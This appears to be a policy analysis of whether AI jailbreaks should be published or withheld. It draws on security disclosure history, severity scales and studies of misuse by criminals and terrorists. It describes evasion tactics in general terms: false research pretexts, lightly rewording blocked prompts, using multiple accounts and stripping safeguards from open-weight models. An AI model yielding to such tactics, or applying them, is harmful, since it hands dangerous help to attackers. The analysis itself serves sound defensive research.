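Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already know of the problem, how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to spread. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no cheap remedy, and people would have had to change locks by hand all over the world. A software company, by contrast, can often send a patch to every user over the internet.

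Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant share of cases, and that this will happen more often than it does in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. When criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive, they exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no one can patch.

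This reason applies only partly to jailbreaks. The developer of a hosted model can change the model or its safety classifiers for all users at once, as a software company can. But CNAS argues that every model is vulnerable in principle, because it learns the boundary between answering and refusing from examples and can only approximate it. So a developer may be able to block one prompt quickly, while the general weakness lasts for years.

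### Scales of severity

The proposals from Anthropic and CNAS for grading jailbreaks use similar factors, although for a different purpose. Anthropic's draft scale, published in July 2026 when the company restored access to Claude Fable 5, is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding scores on four axes:

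- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different hacking tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Capability gain in Anthropic's scoring thus works much like harm per day in the formula. The total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise, for instance when no fix is likely soon.

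Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a large capability gain. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give them no gain and would rate CJS-0.

CNAS also proposes four axes. Universality is the range of requests a jailbreak works on, and depth is whether it survives in long conversations or when the model carries out extended tasks on its own. Unlocks refers to how dangerous the resulting content is, from material already available to content that enables severe harms otherwise out of reach. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

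| Part of the estimate | Swire | Shevlane and Dafoe | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to get the method another way | Repeated attempts, learning and sharing | Counterfactual possession | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Attackers able to use it | Help to attackers | Ability to absorb and apply it | Ease of weaponization | Diffusion |
| Harm beyond other tools | No separate factor | Potential harm of the misuse | Capability gain and breadth | Unlocks, universality and depth |
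| Time until a fix | Help to defenders | Existence and spread of solutions | Can raise the final level | No axis |

Other scales omit even more of what the estimate needs. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a program that pays researchers for reporting AI flaws, scores a jailbreak out of 10. Four of the points depend on how many companies and models the jailbreak affects, and the rest depend on its range of subjects and the danger of its outputs. The score has no separate term for what attackers could already do or how easily they could find the technique.

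Resilient Cyber warns that severity scores of any kind can mislead. The software industry's standard score, CVSS, does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, and a second system, EPSS, emerged to estimate the probability of exploitation within the next 30 days. Severity also depends on the setting, because the same jailbreak does much less damage in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that controls a company's computers.

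The main difficulty in deciding whether to withhold a jailbreak is that being easy to discover raises its severity rating but makes secrecy less valuable. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's examples at the top level, CJS-4, is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks. The developer should repair such a flaw urgently, but another researcher gains almost nothing by keeping the same prompt out of a paper. A technique that took months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability, although such techniques are the most worth keeping secret.

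Researchers could still use the scale by scoring a jailbreak twice, once as if it were withheld and once as if it were published. The specialist technique would score zero for discoverability if withheld and the full score if published, while a technique that anyone could easily find would get the full score both times. The difference between the two scores indicates how much publication would add to the danger.

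## Do people who misuse AI models need published jailbreaks?

A published jailbreak helps an attacker only if they lack a working method, would come across it, and cannot get similar help elsewhere. A fraudster who never reads research papers may still find the prompt if somebody copies it to a forum.

Nobody has counted the people who meet all of these conditions. Studies of online forums, banned accounts and one terrorist group give some idea of who they might be.

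### Jailbreaks shared online

In 2023, people could easily find working jailbreaks online. Five of the 1,405 prompts that Shen and colleagues collected succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

Far more people read these prompts than wrote them, though many were probably just curious. Reddit's main jailbreaking forum had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts had posted the 225 prompts in the collection. With so many prompts already available, withholding one more would have protected very little.

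A version of ChatGPT released in November 2023 reduced 71% of the prompts to a success rate below 10%. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 48% to 86%. The update therefore stopped many people who could only copy and paste prompts, but was much less effective against people willing to edit them.

Shared jailbreaks now seem to stop working much sooner. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely and later added a smaller sample running to July 2026. Forum members had some early success with jailbreaking, but after late 2024 they complained that methods were hard to find and usually worked for only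 a few days or a week. They were still asking for jailbreaks in 2026, but the methods on offer had become more elaborate.

Keeping such a short-lived jailbreak secret prevents only a few days of use. But shared jailbreaks may fail quickly partly because developers can read the forums too, so a jailbreak that its finder neither publishes nor reports could work for much longer.

The forums also advertised paid "Dark AI" services, which promised chatbots without safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to these services but no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully to learn hacking or build working tools. People who said they had developed one of the best-known services admitted that anyone could match its results with a familiar jailbreak on ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which traced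 212 services selling access to jailbroken models in 2023 to only eight underlying systems.

Much of the criminal work on these forums did not require a jailbreak. Members used AI to write ordinary code, fill websites with text and produce ebooks to sell. For hacking, they mostly used scripts other people had already written. Some described jailbreaking as a form of social engineering, which hackers used long before chatbots existed to manipulate people into giving up information or access.

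This evidence covers low-level cybercrime and provides little information about organised gangs or government hackers. People with a working method also have a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers on these forums would gain customers and status by demonstrating real success, so some sign of it should have appeared.

### Banned accounts

AI companies can see what their users type, which is better evidence than posts on any forum. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, and 80% had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better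 detection may explain part of the increase.

An account's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of its risk score. Some of the more worrying users could therefore have modest skills, and a ready-made jailbreak should help such people most. But Guru and colleagues sorted the accounts by hacking technique and risk, not by how they got past Claude's safeguards, so the analysis cannot show how many users copied a published prompt, how many invented a pretext and how many met no refusal.

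Anthropic could check whether people who misuse its models use published jailbreaks by comparing prompts from banned accounts with published templates, counting lightly edited copies as matches. A high match rate would be strong evidence that they do. A low rate would be harder to interpret, since someone can take an idea from a paper without copying its words.

Even that comparison would cover only the people Anthropic caught. The 832 accounts are a subset of those it banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify their activity. If known jailbreak texts are easy to detect, people who copy them will be caught more often than people who write their own, and so will be overrepresented among the banned accounts. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer will not appear in a company's records.

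### Boko Haram's training

The clearest account of offenders learning to jailbreak comes from Nigeria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. The claim comes from a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich, published by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the group's two main factions.

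HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* cites interviewees who said that foreign jihadists visited camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak models. The trainers supplied laptops, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. If a model refused a request, trained users could ask the trainers for help, and if a company blocked their account, they could switch to another. ASIS International adds that the factions set up AI teams of 5 to 20 people, who questioned the models and passed on the answers.

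Some of their methods were simple. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists jailbreaking, deceptive prompts and using several accounts. According to a New York Times report relayed in Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots to Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, the group disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects.

These are former members' recollections, and Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities or test whether the group's methods would defeat the latest safeguards. Some of the requests were for general information that a model might give anyone. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

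The commanders learned from people they knew, so they did not need to find a publication themselves. Their trainers, however, may have copied public prompts or adapted ideas from research. Withholding a prompt could in principle keep it from the trainers and so from everyone they taught. But a group with paid accounts, dedicated staff and outside help can keep trying until something works, so lacking one prompt would probably not hinder it much unless the model was very hard to jailbreak.

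### Help without a jailbreak

An offender may also succeed just by lying about why they are asking. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a test by Tech Against Terrorism. The testers sent 27 models questions about 26 kinds of terrorist misuse and graded nearly 2,500 responses. They asked each question once, without a jailbreak or any follow-up. The models complied 17% of the time when the question came with an openly harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the same question came from someone claiming to be a researcher.

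Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security (avoiding detection) and planning by AI agents. A terrorist who wants help with the latter tasks often doesn't need a jailbreak.

These averages are a poor guide to the best-defended models, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight and only four were closed, or available only through a company's service. Claude ranked among the safest, so a false explanation that works on a weakly guarded model may fail on it. A published jailbreak could therefore still help someone who needs a particular closed model, but many offenders don't need one. Forum members told each other that the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than its American competitors.

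Tech Against Terrorism compared AI models' answers with the results of equivalent web searches run by software. On weapons subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. One such answer is an easy threshold to meet, but the results do suggest that search is not a full substitute for a chatbot, although people who think jailbreaks add little often say that search engines provide the same information. The results also weaken the case for withholding jailbreaks, since the models gave these answers without one.

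Open-weight models offer a more dependable alternative, because users can remove their safeguards permanently. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which this cost less than $200 and reduced a large model's refusals to about 1%. Most users do not have to do this themselves, because others share altered models online. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average. The two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's test complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

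Some companies now openly offer models without many of the usual safeguards. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Palo Alto startup that launched such a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3.

There are signs that some offenders are looking beyond jailbreaks of closed models. An article on Puresource News describes a cybercrime forum where someone asked how to get around safeguards for scam calls, and another user recommended a tool that removes them from open-weight models. The article also mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. These are isolated cases, and the second is only a boast.

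### How far open-weight models trail

The benefit of hiding a jailbreak of a closed model depends on how far open-weight models trail behind it. The International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by the British government, estimated that they were less than one year behind, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026).

*Guardrails Under Test* reports that British and American government evaluators tested models' hacking ability with a simulated attack of 32 steps. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits software flaws, so an attacker would not have needed to remove them for that purpose. These figures date from mid-2026, and newer open-weight models have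 appeared since.

A jailbreak of a closed model is most useful for tasks that open-weight models can't do as well. Withholding the jailbreak doesn't stop someone who wants convincing scam emails, because an open-weight model can already write them. But it can prevent someone from getting help with the later stages of a difficult attack, which may require the closed model.

The gap between open-weight and closed models also limits how long withholding a jailbreak can protect people. If open-weight models take 12 months to match a new closed model, a jailbreak found six months after that model's release is worth withholding for only six more months.

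An open-weight model may be a worse substitute than test scores suggest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and is far too large for a home computer. An attacker would need expensive equipment or someone willing to run the model for them. Removing safeguards can also make a model perform worse. Members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied complained that the models they could run themselves were slow and much less useful than the leading chatbots.

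*Guardrails Under Test* nonetheless calls an altered open-weight model close to an ideal terrorist technology, because it is cheap, simple to use and hard to monitor. The two views are partly about different uses, since a model too weak to write reliable malware can still answer questions about weapons or planning. Timing also matters, because the forum data end on July 10, 2026, 17 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3's files.

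### Small savings of effort

The alternatives matter less if some offenders will not make the effort to use them. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a chatbot can help a lone person drifting towards violence without supplying one decisive secret. Over a long conversation, it might correct a misunderstanding, ease a doubt or simply take the plan seriously, and these small contributions can add up. On this view, even a ready-made jailbreak that saves only an hour's work could be dangerous, because an impulsive person might otherwise give up.

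Some evidence suggests that small obstacles reduce misuse. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards had made it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime at scale. They also discuss sexual images made without the subject's consent. In 2023, a forum member was selling such images for about a dollar each, which suggests that many buyers could not or would not make their own. In early 2026, the chatbot Grok, which was built into the platform X, let ordinary users generate similar images with little effort, and the resulting abuse led to calls to ban X. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring how well safeguards work by tracking the prices that such sellers charge.

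But these examples compare a model that has safeguards with one that has few. Withholding a single prompt makes a much smaller difference, unless the public prompts have all stopped working. In that case, publishing a new one could give many unskilled people access at once, until the developer blocked it.

Open-weight models are also a less practical alternative for these people than for an organised group, because pasting a prompt into an app already on their phone takes less effort than choosing, downloading and running a model. This is a good reason to withhold a template that works on a popular chatbot, even when experts have other options. Withholding it helps less if the chatbot also accepts a user's claim to be a researcher, since making that claim is even easier than pasting a template.

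Little is known about how lone offenders get past safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI provided practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths, but that total does not show how many involved a jailbreak. Some help may not require one. The German broadcaster DW reports that a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto before stabbing classmates in May 2025. Chat logs from cases like these could show whether the attacker pasted in a published jailbreak, invented an excuse or asked directly.

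## What happened in computer security when attack details were published or held back?

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish working attacks, and they have measured the results across thousands of software flaws. Most measurements suggest that attacks start sooner when someone publishes a working method before a fix exists. The evidence is more mixed on whether publication speeds up the fix, and some findings do not apply to jailbreaks.

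### From locks to software

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two of the most trusted locks in Britain, made by the firms of Chubb and Bramah. People then argued over whether anyone should discuss such weaknesses in public. Hobbs and Dodd defended open discussion in their *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). Its editor, Charles Tomlinson, wrote in the book that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than any author could teach them. He compared the dispute to a recent scandal over watered-down milk, in which the milkmen had known the tricks all along, so only their customers learned anything from the exposure.

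Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* gives a reason to doubt this. According to the treatise, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained Hobbs's method nearly 20 years earlier, but very few people knew about it. By picking the locks, Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", at least those with the right tools and fingers. A published method can therefore remain obscure for years until someone demonstrates it on a famous lock. This is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard, and it weakens the argument that publishing a jailbreak is harmless because its components are already in print.

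In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Opponents of secrecy often cite this rule. Only the key, a short secret, should need protection. Thousands of soldiers may use the same system for years, so the enemy will probably learn the design eventually. Replacing a design is slow and expensive, but an army can change its keys overnight.

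Kerckhoffs's principle is about what designers should assume about their adversaries. It does not require them to publish their designs, and it offers no guidance to someone who has found a way to break a system that people still use. For a chatbot, it implies that a developer should not rely on a safety classifier that works only while its rules stay secret. If a model's safeguards fail whenever a user pastes in a certain paragraph, the developer needs to repair them. Whether to publish that paragraph before the repair is a separate question, which depends on who would read it, how soon they would have found it anyway and whether publishing it would speed up the repair.

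By the 1990s the dispute had moved to software. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, published advisories that warned users and linked to a patch if one existed. Members of mailing lists such as Bugtraq often published all the details of a flaw at once, sometimes including exploit code, a program that uses the flaw to attack. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, said software companies acted only under public pressure. Opponents said full disclosure left users defenceless until a patch arrived.

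Bilge and Dumitras (2012) observe in *Before We Knew It* that most participants in the disclosure debate expected disclosure to increase attacks. Supporters were counting on the increase to make companies act, so the two sides disagreed over whether faster patching was worth the additional attacks.

Many researchers eventually adopted coordinated disclosure, usually with a deadline after which they publish even if no patch exists. CyberScoop describes 90 days as a conventional deadline. This gives companies time to fix the flaw, but they know that ignoring the report will not keep it secret.

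### Attacks before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras measured what happens when a secret flaw becomes public, using records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched older download records for when those files first appeared. If a file was circulating before anyone publicly disclosed the flaw, attackers had been using a zero-day, a flaw that defenders do not yet know about or cannot yet fix.

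They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days. Attackers had used them for 312 days on average before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months, but had used 15 of the 18 against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw.

Both sides of the debate can cite these results. Before the flaws were made public, the most capable attackers had about ten months to exploit them while defenders knew nothing. A much larger group joined in after disclosure, which suggests that secrecy had kept the flaws from that group.

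The size of the increase is uncertain. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards, so some of the jump may come from the change in measurement. Their method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had identified. The study's "disclosures" include ordinary announcements that came with a patch, so it does not isolate the effect of publishing a working attack.

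An earlier experiment did separate flaws with patches from flaws without them. Researchers examined traffic to 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine weeks spread between November 2002 and December 2003. They counted attempts to exploit each of 328 randomly chosen flaws. In a simple comparison with flaws that stayed secret, publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day, while publishing it with a patch added about 0.25. The size of these effects differed in other statistical models, and in one, releasing a patch for a known flaw appeared to increase attacks. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so the estimates come from a small sample.

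On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but only 16 days after if there was one. A patch discloses part of the attack because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the company changed, and so learn where the flaw was.

### Does publication speed up the repair?

Disclosure helps defenders most if it makes companies act sooner. Arora and colleagues and Cavusoglu and colleagues used methods inspired by game theory and reached opposite conclusions about whether patches would promptly follow disclosure, according to Bilge and Dumitras. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang later examined records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database, and concluded in 2005 that early disclosure did lead companies to release patches sooner.

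Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure with limited disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw first tells the software company or security firms. They matched 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to a national database of software flaws. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

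After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more firms, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra explain in LSE Business Review that attackers abandon a flaw when it stops working, so the earlier end suggests that defenders also moved faster. The earlier formula represents this kind of benefit as the difference between T and T′.

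Full disclosure could do more harm even if the number of attacks stayed the same, because early attacks are more likely to hit unprotected systems. It also exposed more firms to at least one attack. The effect of full disclosure was greater when many flaws were reported at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. But firms that could respond quickly may have been safer having the information. Ransbotham and Mitra did not conclude that limited disclosure was always better, and they warned that openness might harm poorer or less sophisticated groups more.

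Nobody assigned the flaws to full or limited disclosure at random. People may have been more likely to publish some kinds of flaw immediately, and attackers may have preferred those kinds regardless of how they were disclosed. The same problem affects every study of this question, including the largest.

### Published exploit code

Reports that withhold a jailbreak's prompt usually still disclose that the jailbreak exists, so the closest comparison in software is between known flaws with published exploit code and known flaws without it. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) made this comparison with data on almost 60,000 flaws catalogued from 2017 to 2020. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the report and supplied records from nearly 500 organisations. Fortinet, a maker of security equipment, provided data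 on attacks.

Attackers had used 3.7% of the flaws, 6.5% had published exploit code, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers had used about 20% of the flaws with published code, compared with about 2.6% of the others. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with published code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations.

Published code probably explains part of this difference, since it lets people attack without working out the method themselves. But people write exploit code for the flaws most useful to attackers, and some write it because attacks have already begun. Published code also makes attacks easier to recognise, so security products may miss more attacks on flaws without published code.

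Cyentia also compared flaws whose exploit code appeared before the patch with those whose code appeared afterwards. Attacks occurred 98 days earlier on average when the code came first. An earlier Cyentia Institute report, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), found a similar pattern in 473 flaws that attackers had used. It estimated that attackers had the advantage for about 9 of the 15 months studied, and for 12 of the 15 when exploit code preceded the patch.

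The 98-day figure depends partly on how quickly companies released patches, because Cyentia counted from the patch date. If attacks on two flaws begin on the same day, but one flaw is patched in January and the other in April, attacks on the second will seem to have begun three months earlier. If exploit code tends to come before the patch when companies are slow to release one, some of the 98 days will reflect late patches rather than early attacks.

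Cyentia found that defenders responded more slowly when exploit code was released before the patch. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix their systems, compared with 53 when the patch came first. Security companies were also later to release signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise an attack. Cyentia concluded that early release harms defenders, and said it had ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks.

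That goes too far. The 63 and 53 days begin when the flaw entered the public catalogue, so they leave out the time before that, when a company may ignore a private report for months. Supporters of full disclosure are mainly worried about this earlier delay. The results are good evidence against publishing exploit code when the company is already working on a patch, but much weaker evidence about what to do when the company has refused to act.

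For jailbreaks, the finding about ready-made code is probably the most useful in this literature. Aiming exploit code at a target may still take technical skill, but almost anyone can paste a jailbreak template into a chatbot. If published code attracts many more attackers to a software flaw, a published template could have at least as strong an effect, provided the jailbreak offers something attackers want and cannot easily get elsewhere.

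### How often do others find the same flaw?

Two studies published in 2017 estimated how often people working independently find the same software flaw. One was *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation. The other, *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined public reports of flaws in four widely used pieces of software.

| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
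|---|---|---|
| The flaws | 207 zero-days, with their exploits, from 2002 to 2016 | More than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
| Who found them | A private group whose skills resembled a government's | Outside researchers and the software makers' own staff and tools |
| What counted as rediscovery | Someone else found the flaw and it became public | A second party reported the same flaw before it became public |
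| Result | 5.7% after one year | 12.7% overall |

CyberScoop reports that outsiders had found only 0.87% of the flaws in RAND's study after 90 days, but 40% after 14 years. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017), reports that the flaws stayed undiscovered by the public for 6.9 years on average.

Herr, Schneier and Morris found that rediscovery rates varied widely between products. Two parties had reported the same flaw in 10.8% of cases for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but in only two of 57 cases for OpenSSL, an encryption library. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This could mean people often find a flaw at about the same time, perhaps because new code or a new technique has drawn them to it. But the records would miss most later rediscoveries,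 because people have little reason to report a flaw again once the company has published a patch.

The two teams disagree mainly because they measured different things. RAND studied flaws from specialists who wanted to keep them secret and so had reason to prefer flaws that others would not find. Many of the flaws in the other study came from researchers seeking rewards, who often examine the same popular software with similar tools. Those researchers also had to report their discoveries, while RAND could not see most discoveries that were kept private.

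Böck, a critic of the RAND study, argues that nobody could know how many of the flaws outsiders had found without seeing what every other group held. If a foreign intelligence agency had found half of them and told no one, RAND's figure would have been the same. The 5.7% is therefore better read as the share of the flaws that became public in a year.

The rate also depends on small choices in counting. An earlier study of Chrome put it at 4.6%, and the slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues gave 6.2%. Herr, Schneier and Morris reached 10.8% after checking the records by hand and removing cases where the same person, or Google's own testing system, had reported a flaw twice.

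Even a perfectly measured rate would not show how much secrecy protects. The same slides give two possible explanations for a low rate. Flaws may be hard to find, in which case a secret one will probably stay secret. Or there may be so many that two people searching the same program rarely find the same one. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and two attackers each find 10. The second attacker has only a 1% chance of having found any particular flaw on the first attacker's list but still has 10 ways in, so hiding that list would make almost no difference.

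This matters even more for jailbreaks, because an attacker doesn't need the same prompt, only an equally useful one. Two people will almost never write the same long prompt word for word, so counting only exact matches would put the rediscovery rate close to zero and make withholding look very effective. The software studies did not measure how long it takes to find an equally useful prompt, so their percentages should not be used to estimate how long a jailbreak will stay secret.

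### Exploits written with AI

The attacks in these studies date from 2020 or earlier, before AI models could write exploits for many real flaws. Even then, Bilge and Dumitras found that, of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers went on to use, attackers exploited 42% within 30 days. They also cite 2008 work by Brumley and colleagues, who showed that a program could create exploits by analyzing a patch.

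AI lets many more people do this kind of work, since even models less capable than Claude Fable 5 can now exploit some software flaws. An attacker who can ask such a model what a patch fixes has less need for a researcher's exploit code. Withholding that code after the patch is released should therefore give defenders less extra time than it did in 2020. Before the release, attackers have less to work from, so the details may still be worth withholding.

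AI should also make rediscovery more common. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted a flaw as rediscovered if both an outsider and Google's automated testing system found it, because attackers can use similar tools. If thousands of people now ask the same few models to examine the same popular programs, many will probably find the same flaws. The rates from 2017 may therefore be too low for flaws that a widely available model can find. Software companies can also use these models to find and repair flaws in their own code before anyone else reports them.

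The same change affects attacks on AI systems. In November 2025, the security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox criticised testers who publish collections of prompt injections. Cox argued that these attacks have no complete fix, since a developer could block 50,000 prompts and leave a nearly infinite number of variants. By this reasoning, defenders gain nothing from publication, while an attacker gets a working prompt and, if a developer blocks it, can change it until it works again.

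Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replied that people had made similar objections to Metasploit, a public toolkit of software exploits. Miessler argued that a defence that stops 50% to 90% of attacks is still valuable, and that attackers can already use AI to build systems that combine and vary known attacks. Miessler also cited research in favour of openness, but this adds little to the argument because an AI system conducted the research and the results were mixed.

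Both arguments also weaken the positions they are meant to support. If the variants are nearly infinite and easy to reach, as Cox says, hiding one prompt will not stop an attacker for long. Miessler says AI can produce attacks on demand, which would let defenders produce their own and rely less on published ones. A published example therefore matters most when the target is hard to break, because AI tools could turn one working prompt into many more.

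The two differ less in practice than they seem to. Miessler says careful testers share techniques and categories of attack but withhold the exact prompts that worked against a customer. Most of the jailbreak researchers in this debate have adopted roughly the same compromise.

### Patches and repairs to models

A software patch protects only the people who install it. Cyentia found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP. A researcher who publishes exploit code on the day the patch is released can therefore endanger users for years.

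A company that runs its own chatbot does not have this problem, because its repairs reach every user at once. The repairs also reveal less, because attackers cannot compare the old and new versions on their own computers, as they can with most software, and have to probe the service to find out what changed. Both differences are reasons to publish soon after a repair, if the repair is complete.

Open-weight models are more like abandoned software, except that some users want to keep the flaw. The person who decides whether to install an ordinary software patch is usually the person it protects, but the person running an open-weight model may be the attacker, who will keep the old version.

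Fixes to chatbots are often less complete than software patches. A programmer can sometimes remove the exact mistake that allowed an attack, but a model trained to refuse one prompt may still answer a lightly edited version, as happened after ChatGPT's update in November 2023.

Publishing after the fix is therefore safer for a software flaw with a complete and widely installed patch than for a jailbreak whose exact wording has stopped working. The finder of a jailbreak can test the fix by trying several reworded versions of the prompt, or ask the developer to do so. If the reworded versions still work, the original text remains useful to attackers even though the model now refuses it.

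## Does hiding a model's harmful answers help if the prompt can be rebuilt?

Researchers who describe a jailbreak in some detail often black out the model's answers. Critics object that anyone who can rebuild the prompt can ask the same question and get their own answer. If so, hiding the answers protects only against readers who could not or would not run the attack.

Many readers may be unable or unwilling to rebuild the prompt and get the answer themselves. Some have no account with the developer, or have lost one. Others lack the patience, or fear that the developer will notice what they type. Some will read the paper only after the developer has blocked the attack, when the prompt no longer works but a published answer is still just as useful.

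Hiding a harmful answer from readers who would run the attack works only if the developer blocks the attack before those readers can rebuild the prompt, and only if no other model will give the answer.

The critics also overlook that a rebuilt prompt may not produce an answer as good as the one the researchers got, because models can answer the same question differently each time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes an experiment that sent 50 harmful requests to the older model Llama 2, 100 times each, without any jailbreak. For half the requests, a strict automated grader counted at least one of the 100 answers as harmful. A researcher who makes many attempts and publishes the best answer saves readers from making those attempts themselves.

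### Expert confirmation

A jailbroken model can sound equally confident whether its answer is correct, wrong or missing a step, and an untrained user may be unable to tell which it is. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Jailbreak Tax* that judging whether a bomb design would work takes considerable expertise. If a paper prints an answer and reports that a specialist found it correct, the specialist's opinion adds information that the model's answer alone does not provide.

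A specialist's confirmation that an answer is correct helps an attacker more when the answer is hard to check. Suppose one in five of a model's answers to a question is correct. An attacker testing them one at a time would need about five tries on average. That may take an afternoon if the answers are hacking programs, but if they are instructions for a weapon, each try could take months and risk injury or arrest.

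Reporting that a named model correctly answered a particular harmful question can be dangerous even if the paper withholds the answer, because someone who rebuilds the prompt knows which model to ask and has reason to trust the reply. Reporting only an average score over a hundred questions reveals much less.

Releasing grading software raises a similar concern. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks whether jailbroken answers are correct. They acknowledge that attackers could use such a tool to learn which answers would work and improve their attacks, but they released it because they expected defenders to benefit more.

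### Facts, procedures and finished products

Some harmful answers contain only textbook information. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) assembled 313 questions that leading models refuse but that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. They chose such questions partly so that researchers could publish the answers without creating an information hazard. Hiding such answers offers little protection, even if the jailbreak is hard to rebuild.

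A procedure may be more dangerous than the facts it contains. Even if every fact is public, someone has to find the right ones, put them in order and fill the gaps, and a good answer does that work for the reader. Most harmful requests that produce multi-step answers seem to seek this help. Wu and colleagues examined 322 such requests from five collections and found that about 95% asked for instructions to carry out. So an answer isn't necessarily harmless to publish just because everything in it is already online.

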